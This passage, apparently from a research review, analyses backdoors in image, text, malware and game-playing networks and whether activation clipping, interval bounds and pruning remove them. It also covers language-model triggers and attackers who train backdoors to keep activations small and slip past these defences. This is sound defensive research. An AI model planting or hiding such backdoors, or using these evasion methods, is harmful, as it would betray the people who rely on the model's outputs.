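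The matching step was essential. When Lin and colleagues averaged the pruned and original networks without it, the patch's success rate rose again to 81.1%. Their default of equal weighting presumably left the suspect neurons at about half their original weights. If so, the patch's effect was stronger than it needed to be, and a defence can weaken the responsible channels considerably without changing the network's output. The blended trigger's success rate was only 16.8% after the same averaging.

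The ImageNet results in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* are harder to interpret. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning meant to correct neurons with unusually large weights, brought the success rates of five of the eight attacks below 20%, while CLP did so for one. FT-SAM reduced WaNet's success rate from 100% to 0.7%. Those networks may have had unusually large weights even though CLP's pruning didn't disable the backdoors. But FT-SAM used clean images and could adjust all the weights, so its success doesn't prove that the largest ones were responsible.

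Two attacks on CIFAR-10 are better candidates for backdoors without outlying weights. After CLP, Narcissus still succeeded 97.8% of the time and Adap-Blend 99.6%, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point in both cases. Some of their channels may still respond strongly to the trigger. Researchers could check by using BackdoorBench's tools to measure trigger-activated change and Lipschitz bounds in the networks where CLP failed. If the channels most sensitive to the trigger had ordinary Lipschitz bounds, CLP's index would be a poor way to find them. If a backdoored network had no unusually sensitive channels, that would contradict the assumption behind CLP.

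## Evidence from text, malware and game-playing models

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks that classify images, and text models differ from these in ways that could matter. A trigger in text can be a word, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. Most text models are also transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and update it at each layer. These numbers can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

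### Intervals for text classifiers

In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in BERT, a 110-million-parameter transformer, by poisoning 20% of its training texts. They used datasets of film reviews, Yelp reviews, offensive posts and news articles. One trigger was a rare string such as "cf", and another was the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". A third rewrote the whole text in the style of the Bible, and a fourth gave it a fixed syntax that opens with a subordinate clause. The last two contain no fixed word that a defender could find and delete.

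Their defence adapts MMBM, which learns one upper cap per channel in image models. BadActs learns a lower limit as well and replaces each activation $a$ with $\max\{\min\{a, z^{\text{up}}\}, z^{\text{low}}\}$. It chooses the limits by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,|Y|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c\in Y}\big[\bar g_c(x)-g_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_l\|z_l^{\text{up}}-z_l^{\text{low}}\|_2$$

on a small set of clean texts. The first term keeps the logits close to their original values, as in MMBM, but the second penalises the width of the intervals instead of the size of the caps. Suppose a neuron always lies between 50 and 51 on clean text. MMBM would push hard on its cap of 51, while BadActs has a width of only 1 to shrink. If a trigger lowers the neuron to 3, BadActs raises it back to 50.

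The intervals would distort some clean texts, so BadActs first scores each text by the share of neurons that stay within three standard deviations of their clean mean:

$$\text{NAS}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_i-\mu_i|\le 3\sigma_i\,\big].$$

Here $r_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and BERT has 12 layers of 768 neurons, so $N$ is 9,216. If the activations were Gaussian, about 25 neurons would fall outside their range on an average clean text. The score does not reflect whether an activation is above or below its range, or by how much. BadActs applies the intervals only to texts that score below a threshold, which also flags 20% of the clean validation texts.

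A randomly chosen triggered text looked more abnormal than a randomly chosen clean one 95.8% of the time, averaged over all attacks and datasets. The figure was still 92.0% when counting only departures of more than five standard deviations. Triggers therefore push some neurons' activations far outside their range on clean text, although these activations need not be large compared with those of other neurons.

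The table shows the repair results as percentages, averaged over the four datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of an unattacked model on the same triggered texts.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BadActs | Recovered accuracy, BadActs | Accuracy of an unattacked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 | 9.9 | 88.7 | 93.9 |
| Sentence | 100.0 | 15.5 | 82.5 | 90.7 |
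| Style | 90.2 | 35.7 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| Syntax | 98.5 | 34.6 | 61.5 | 76.1 |

(The syntax figure corrects an apparent misprint that repeats the recovered accuracy on film reviews as the attack success rate.) Average clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.1%. Under two rival defences that delete suspicious words, the style and syntax triggers still succeeded at least 87% of the time on every dataset.

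Some of the remaining errors have little to do with the backdoor, because rewriting a text can obscure its meaning. Among offensive posts rewritten with the syntax trigger, an unattacked model misclassified 39.7% and the repaired model 46.3%. On film reviews, however, the error rates were 18.2% and 48.8%, so much of that backdoor was still working.

Yi and colleagues also applied the intervals to every text, without the scoring step, which makes it easier to see how much the backdoors depended on abnormal values. For the rare-word trigger on offensive posts, clean accuracy fell by only 0.5 points and the attack success rate was 6.2%, so that backdoor evidently needed activations outside the normal range. For the syntax trigger on film reviews, the intervals damaged ordinary classification but left much of the backdoor intact. Clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 81.9%, and the attack still succeeded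 42.8% of the time. The experiments don't compare two-sided intervals with upper caps alone, so they don't measure how much the lower limits helped.

### Large activations that clean transformers need

Larger transformers pose a further complication because ordinary language models with no known backdoor contain a few enormous activations, as *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the largest was about 2,600, while the median activation was 0.2. A layer's output for a short text had at most four of these enormous values among roughly 40,000. They appeared only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, and always in the same two positions in the token's list of values.

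A defence that looked for extreme values would find these massive activations first, and removing them would badly damage the model. When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero in one layer, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Setting the massive ones to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%, so accuracy depends on their being large but hardly at all on how they vary from text to text. They therefore act as constants, unlike a trigger detector, which has to change when the trigger appears.

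Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, attribute the harm to normalisation. Many transformers divide the numbers in a token's list by their root mean square, computed separately for each token. Suppose a list has 99 values of size 1 and one of size 100. The root mean square is about 10, so the 99 ordinary values shrink to about 0.1. If a defence caps the large value at 10, the root mean square drops to about 1.4, and the ordinary values become about 0.7 instead of 0.1. In the image models, batch normalisation uses fixed statistics, so capping one channel doesn't rescale the others in this way.

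Qiu and colleagues tested activation caps while training models with 2 billion parameters. Training broke down with caps of 100 or lower, but with a cap of 1,000 it finished with a slightly higher loss. In models with a gate that rescales attention's output, even a cap of 10 did little harm. The problem therefore depends on the architecture, and some newer models largely avoid it. The largest activation they found in Qwen3-Next was 38.5, and GPT-OSS had no massive activations either, although both had a few positions with consistently higher values than the rest.

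Pruning by weight size could have the same problem. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), earlier work tied massive activations to unusually large weights and found that disturbing those weights made the model collapse. A rule that removes the channels with the largest weights might therefore remove weights the model needs.

An interval such as the one in BadActs is safer in principle, because it can enclose a large constant. But the value at the same position in the activation vector can be massive at one token and ordinary at the next. A single interval for all tokens would have to run from near zero to more than 2,000, which would give almost no protection at the ordinary tokens. Separate intervals for the special tokens would avoid this problem. BadActs was built and tested on BERT, so its results don't show whether intervals would work in a model like LLaMA2.

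### Triggers inside large language models

There is little direct evidence on capping in backdoored large language models. No published work seems to have tested MMBM-style caps or BadActs-style intervals in a generative model. The closest experiment is the feature clamping in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, described earlier. The paper also reports the average activation of the extracted features in a clean and a backdoored version of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each with and without the trigger. The table shows one example of each kind of feature found.

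| Kind of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited by the trigger | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Silenced by the trigger | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Shared with ordinary text | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Changed by the poisoning | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The trigger raises the recruited feature 35-fold, so the feature fits the outlier account when compared with its own past values. But its value of 14.1 is only half what the shared feature reaches on clean text, so a single cap for all features would miss it. The silenced feature contributed even more to the attacker's answer than the recruited one, and no upper cap could restore it. The last feature is the hardest for a defender to notice because its value is almost the same with and without the trigger.

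The mix of feature types depended on how the attacker had poisoned the data. When the poisoned texts had false labels, 91 of the 180 most important features across three kinds of trigger were recruited features. With clean-label poisoning, only 38 were recruited, and shared features were the largest group, with 74. Clamping the suspicious features to reference values cut the attack success rate to at most 10.8% in most settings with false labels and at most 15.4% in most clean-label settings. Clamping can raise a feature as well as lower it, so this result is better evidence for correcting abnormal values in both directions than for capping them.

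Other work on language models has found backdoors that resemble normal processing. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, in which a short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. They identified the ten attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text. Between three and six heads were on both lists, when chance would give almost none. They conclude that defences based on abnormal activations can miss backdoors like this one. This goes a little further than the evidence, because they compared the direction of the heads' outputs, not their size, so a shared head could still respond unusually strongly to the trigger.

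*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family and found that the trigger's signal travels through the middle layers separately from the model's usual representation of language. In those layers, a probe trained to recognise the language still classified the triggered text as English. The two results are compatible if the signal passes separately through the middle layers and reaches the ordinary language heads near the end of the network.

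In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. They found that harmful prompts with the trigger produced internal activations similar to those of harmless prompts, so checking whether activations fall within the range for harmless prompts might not reveal the backdoor. Pruning 0.1% of the neurons still reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% across six models, which suggests that a small group of neurons was essential to the backdoor, whether or not their values were extreme.

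Other researchers describe the backdoor as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change across many neurons. Each neuron's share of the pattern can be small, as in case B. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removed backdoors from two families of language models by editing the weights to delete one such direction. Deleting the whole direction also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests, because part of it was involved in refusal, so the method preserves that part. It also needs information about the trigger.

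The abnormality may be in the attention weights rather than in the neurons' activations. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of attention heads in backdoored BERT models concentrates on the trigger's tokens, which rarely happens in clean models. Attention weights can't exceed 1, so a defender would have to look at which tokens they concentrate on.

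Outlier detectors have also had mixed results in tests. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors based on internal activations separated triggered from clean inputs well when the trigger was simple, scoring above 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a harder setting, two of them, including one that used the Mahalanobis distance, did little better than chance.

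### Malware classifiers and game-playing agents

In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effects in networks that classify programs as malicious or harmless, where the attacker wants malware with the trigger to pass as harmless. They ranked the neurons in a small network trained on Windows programs by how much pruning each one reduced the backdoor's effect, and kept the top 20% in each layer. Zheng and colleagues had used the same measure for images.

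Adding the trigger to malware clearly shifted the activations of these neurons in the backdoored network but hardly changed them in a clean one. The shift grew from layer to layer, so a modest change near the input can become a large one near the output. The clean network is a useful but imperfect control, because two networks trained separately needn't use the same neuron for the same purpose, and the selected neurons may have been an arbitrary group in the clean network. The plots also provide evidence about distributions but not about size.

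PBP repairs a backdoored network without capping its activations. It first trains a new network on a small clean dataset while making its activations match the means and variances stored in the backdoored network's batch normalisation layers. It marks the parameters with the largest gradients during this training as suspect. PBP then fine-tunes the backdoored network and, on alternate passes through the data, moves the suspect parameters in the direction that increases the error.

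With 0.5–5% of the data poisoned, PBP reduced attack success on Windows programs from about 99% to 15–18%. Attack success on Android apps fell from 83–100% to 1–13%. Clean accuracy dropped by about 2 to 3 points. With only two classes, every failed attack is also a correct classification. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Windows attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) examined a backdoored agent that had learned by trial and error to cross a grid without stepping in lava. When some lava squares formed a cross, the agent walked into the lava. The trigger uses only objects that belong in the game, so it doesn't stand out the way a coloured patch does.

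Vyas and colleagues recorded 256 neurons in the network that chooses the agent's moves, using 3,219 observations with the trigger in view and 3,682 with the goal in view. Some neurons had clearly different distributions in the two situations, and others showed no significant difference. A third group differed significantly but only slightly, which is unsurprising with so many observations. Part of the difference may arise because a cross of lava looks different from a goal. They also trained an agent without a backdoor but don't report the same comparison for it.

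Their detector sets a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from quantiles of its activations in clean episodes, then counts how many neurons fall outside their limits. Like BadActs, it looks for activations that are either too low or too high. The best of the combinations tried, from nine pairs of limits and 80 count thresholds, used the 2nd and 98th percentiles. It detected 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, but a defender who has never seen the trigger couldn't choose it in this way. The detector also leaves the activations unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the backdoor depends on them.

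### Pruning by change in weights

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes a pruning defence that works on both convolutional networks and transformers because it doesn't use the size of any activation. The method first finds the likely target class by training the network to make errors on a few clean images and checking which class it then favours. Next, it fine-tunes the network so that, on clean images from other classes, the target's logit stays at least 3 below the highest other logit.

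This addresses the total lead that a trigger must overcome. In the earlier examples, the true class led by 8 and the trigger contributed 10. If fine-tuning raised the lead to 11 and the trigger's contribution stayed the same, the attack would fail in both cases A and B, regardless of how many channels carried the contribution.

The method then prunes inputs to the final layer. If $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are that layer's weights before and after fine-tuning and $c$ is the suspected target class, the score for input $j$ is

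$$s_j=\big|W^{(1)}_{c,j}-W^{(0)}_{c,j}\big| .$$

The method removes the inputs with the highest scores, then uses a short round of ordinary training to restore accuracy on the target class. An input with small weights and modest activations can still have a high score if fine-tuning changed it a lot.

The method used a clean set equal to 1% of the test images. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it lowered the average success rate of nine attacks from 96.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. On ImageNet, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from 94.2% to 0.7%. The main tables don't report how often the repaired networks classify triggered images correctly, but a plot for one repaired network shows 387 images misclassified with the trigger and 386 without it.

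On the same CIFAR-10 networks, Li, Jiang and Yi's magnitude-based pruning reduced the average attack success rate to 3.4%. However, it left the success rate of DFST, which can place its backdoor in filters with small weights, at 20.2%. Logit-margin repulsion reduced DFST's success rate to 0.7%.

In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 0.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.6%. Yang and colleagues also varied the required margin, which is the lead that the trigger must overcome, while leaving out a term that stabilises the other classes. The attack success rate was 83.8%, 21.4% and 2.9% with margins of 1, 2 and 5, compared with 93.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Increasing the margin was therefore enough to disable most of this backdoor without limiting individual activations.

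## Backdoors trained to keep activations small

Ordinary training doesn't stop a network from responding to a trigger with large activations. If clipping disables a backdoor trained this way, that backdoor relied on large activations, but others may not. An attacker who controls training can test more rigorously whether backdoors depend on large activations by training the network to keep its activations on triggered images within the normal range. If the backdoor still works and accuracy on clean images doesn't drop, large activations are a by-product of ordinary training rather than something a backdoor needs.

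One backdoor that clearly works with small activations would show that outliers are unnecessary, but a failure to train one might only mean that the attacker's method was poor. People who invent a defence usually run these tests themselves, and they have less reason than a real attacker to keep looking for a better method.

### The stress test of MMAC

Wang and colleagues tested MMAC, their method of learning activation caps, against an attacker who had full control of training, complete knowledge of the defence and the defender's clean images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, using four levels of pressure to keep triggered activations within bounds. The table gives the results as percentages. MMDF compares the original network with its clipped copy.

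| Pressure | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, MMAC | Attack success, MMAC | Clean accuracy, MMDF | Attack success, MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.03 | 87.13 | 2.48 | 89.03 | 0.13 |
| Second | 88.68 | 85.29 | 15.76 | 86.83 | 0.30 |
| Third | 82.33 | 80.51 | 39.40 | 80.62 | 5.57 |
| Highest | 77.77 | 75.21 | 53.08 | 76.85 | 2.28 |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded 100% of the time at every level of pressure. At the lowest pressure, it did little better against MMAC than an ordinary patch backdoor, which has a success rate of 2.21% under that defence. At the highest pressure, the attack still succeeded on more than half of the triggered images after clipping, but clean accuracy was almost 14 points below the 91.41% of an unattacked network.

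Looser caps probably don't explain the rise in attack success. Clipping lowered clean accuracy by between 1.8 and 3.4 points at each level, with no steady trend, so the caps seem to have restricted ordinary activations about equally at every level. More of the trigger's effect must have come from activations below the caps.

We can infer from the MMDF results how far the attacker got in making activations ordinary. MMDF never gives a flagged image the label that the original network chose, which here was always the attacker's target. The attack therefore succeeded only on images that MMDF failed to flag, so at the highest pressure MMDF must have flagged 97.7% of the triggered images. If every activation on an image were below its cap, the original and clipped networks would give identical outputs, and MMDF would have no difference to flag. Nearly all triggered images must therefore still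 have produced some activations above the caps, and clipping these reduced the target's lead by more than it would on a typical clean image.

Training the networks to keep activations small didn't eliminate the large activations, but it made them unnecessary for the attack on about half of the images. Clipping the excess almost always defeats the attack in an ordinary patch network, but the most constrained network still predicted the target class 53% of the time after clipping.

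Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is strongly robust because the attacker can defeat MMAC only with a large loss of accuracy. That is fair for the two highest levels. But at the second level, the attack reduced accuracy by only 2.7 points relative to an unattacked network, while its success rate under clipping rose about sevenfold. A defender without an unattacked network for comparison might not notice this loss, especially if the expected accuracy for the task is unknown.

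### Is the lost accuracy a cost of small activations?

The loss of accuracy grew steadily with the pressure to keep activations small, while the trigger, the architecture and the poisoned data stayed the same, so the pressure caused most of the loss. A plausible reason is that a trigger limited to activations of normal size has to work through many channels at once, as in case B, and ordinary recognition needs those channels too. If so, an attacker can't keep activations small without reducing the model's accuracy.

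But the training set was extreme, with a triggered copy of every image outside the target class. On CIFAR-10, that means 45,000 triggered images added to 50,000 clean ones, so about 53% of the training images carried the target label. Every picture of a bird, for example, appeared once as "bird" and once, with the patch, as the target class. As the network's response to the patch weakens, the two copies look more alike inside the network, and the conflicting labels could start to damage its recognition of clean birds. With far fewer triggered copies, the same restraint might do less damage. This is conjecture, since the experiment didn't vary the amount of poisoning.

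It also lacks a network trained on the same data with no pressure. At the lowest pressure, clean accuracy was 1.4 points below that of an unattacked network, and this gap could come from the poisoning, the pressure or both. Wang and colleagues also give no measure of spread for these results, although they do for most of their other experiments. The drop in MMDF's attack success from 5.57% to 2.28% at the highest pressure may just be variation between training runs.

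The choice of trigger also matters, because a high-contrast patch naturally produces strong activations and may be harder to restrain without losing accuracy. The chessboard backdoor raised activations only slightly, without any special training, and its network had a clean accuracy of 91.3%, so small activations don't always reduce accuracy. The 14-point loss comes from restraining one patch trigger with one method, and another method might keep activations as small with less loss of accuracy.

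### Other defences under the same kind of pressure

The supplement to *UNIT*, which learns a separate cap for each neuron, describes a similar test. The attacker brought triggered activations closer to clean ones, but they were still slightly higher, and UNIT remained effective by clipping the difference. The supplement also considers a backdoor that works on only one class of images and so relies more on that class's features. *UNIT* argues that even this backdoor needs fairly large activations, because clipping stops it. This result supports the claim for the networks trained in the paper but doesn't rule out a better attack.

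Yi and colleagues ran a comparable test on BadActs, which limits activations from above and below. They used film reviews and the same four triggers as in their main experiments. Because there are only two classes, the attack success rates can be calculated from the recovered accuracy.

| Trigger | Attack success after repair, ordinary backdoor (%) | Attack success after repair, restrained backdoor (%) |
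|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 18.9 | 25.0 |
| Sentence | 31.3 | 32.7 |
| Style | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Syntax | 42.8 | 56.4 |

Yi and colleagues describe BadActs as resistant to this attack because the losses are moderate. But the defence was already weak against the style and syntax triggers, and both succeeded more than half the time when the models were trained to keep activations small. The results don't include those models' accuracy before repair, so we can't tell how much accuracy this training sacrificed.

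Restraint greatly reduced the overall distance between triggered and clean activations, yet some neurons stayed far outside their clean range. The average shift can be small even when a few neurons shift a lot. Suppose a trigger shifts each of 100 neurons by 1. If restraint leaves 99 of them unmoved and one shifted by 10, the average shift falls from 1 to 0.1, but the backdoor now depends on a single outlier that a cap could remove. Yi and colleagues take the remaining outliers as a sign that it is hard to make every neuron look normal at once.

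*MM-BD* tests an attacker who limits the lead of the target class instead of individual activations. Keeping the maximum lead ordinary let the attacker escape the paper's detector, with a moderate loss of clean accuracy and attack success. MMBM, the earlier form of clipping, still worked on these networks, leaving an average attack success rate of 2.3% and a clean accuracy of 85.8%. A backdoor can therefore have an ordinary maximum lead and still rely on activations that clipping removes.

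A stronger version of the attack also escaped detection ($p = 0.34$), with a clean accuracy of 88.75% and a success rate of 96.04%. Wang and colleagues give no clipping result for it, so it is unknown whether this network depended on large activations.

### Backdoors without prominent neurons

Using evidence from pruning, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* found that common attacks, including those designed to be hard to see, leave a few prominent neurons that carry much of the backdoor. It also showed that an attacker who controls training can make a working backdoor largely without such neurons, while keeping accuracy on clean inputs similar to that of ordinary backdoored networks.

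This weakens the idea that avoiding outliers must reduce accuracy, but the study's 17 defences did not include activation clipping, so the question remains open for that defence. A neuron's activation can look normal compared with other neurons in its layer and still exceed its own usual range on triggered images. Caps learned separately for each channel might catch that excess even when comparing channels within a layer reveals no outliers.

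*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves under standard hardness assumptions that no efficient test can distinguish certain backdoored image classifiers from versions of the clean model with random noise added. This result concerns weights and doesn't imply that activations stay small when the trigger is present. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove backdoors without detecting them, although the proofs need assumptions about the task the model performs. Clipping and pruning also don't require detecting a backdoor first, but they have no comparable guarantee.

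### A higher price, or a filter for careless attacks

These tests can be read as showing that bounding activations makes a working backdoor harder to create. A person who can only add poisoned images to someone else's training set can't directly control how the network responds to them. The backdoors that kept activations small all required control of training, and the MMAC test also gave the attacker the defender's own clean images. Even then, the patch attack often survived clipping only after a large loss of accuracy, and MMDF still stopped at least 94% of triggered images from receiving the attacker's label. Training a backdoor to keep activations small can also take more computing time. In the *MM-BD* experiments, ordinary training took 35 minutes, while a single further pass through the data took 62 minutes for the basic attack and 642 for the stronger one.

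How much the training time and lost accuracy would deter an attacker depends on who the attacker is. A supplier who plants a backdoor in a finished model already controls training, and can easily spend 642 minutes (under 11 hours) on one graphics card. Only the lost accuracy would seriously deter such a supplier, and the evidence that this loss must be large comes from one trigger on one architecture.

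The other reading is that bounding removes only backdoors whose makers did nothing to limit the network's response. The rise from 2.48% to 53.08% under MMAC supports this, as does the existence of backdoors without prominent neurons. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a general reason to expect this. Every method of finding poisoned examples relies on some assumption about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that defences that inspect activations can fail this way if the trigger's influence is spread over many neurons or if poisoned inputs imitate the statistics of clean ones.

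Whether a backdoor survives depends on the trigger and the defence as well as on the attacker's effort. The chessboard attacker made no effort to keep activations small and needed no control of training, yet still defeated the early version of clipping most of the time. The attackers in the *UNIT* test did try to keep activations small, but they failed.

There are too few tests to say how often a determined attacker would succeed. Abad and colleagues describe tests against attackers who know the defence as almost absent from the literature, although they count about 58% of the defences they reviewed as considering such an attacker (about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). They add that considering such an attacker isn't enough to show that a defence works. In the strongest published test of clipping, activations still exceeded the caps on nearly every triggered image.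 No published experiment has measured a patch backdoor that works reliably with every activation inside its clean range.
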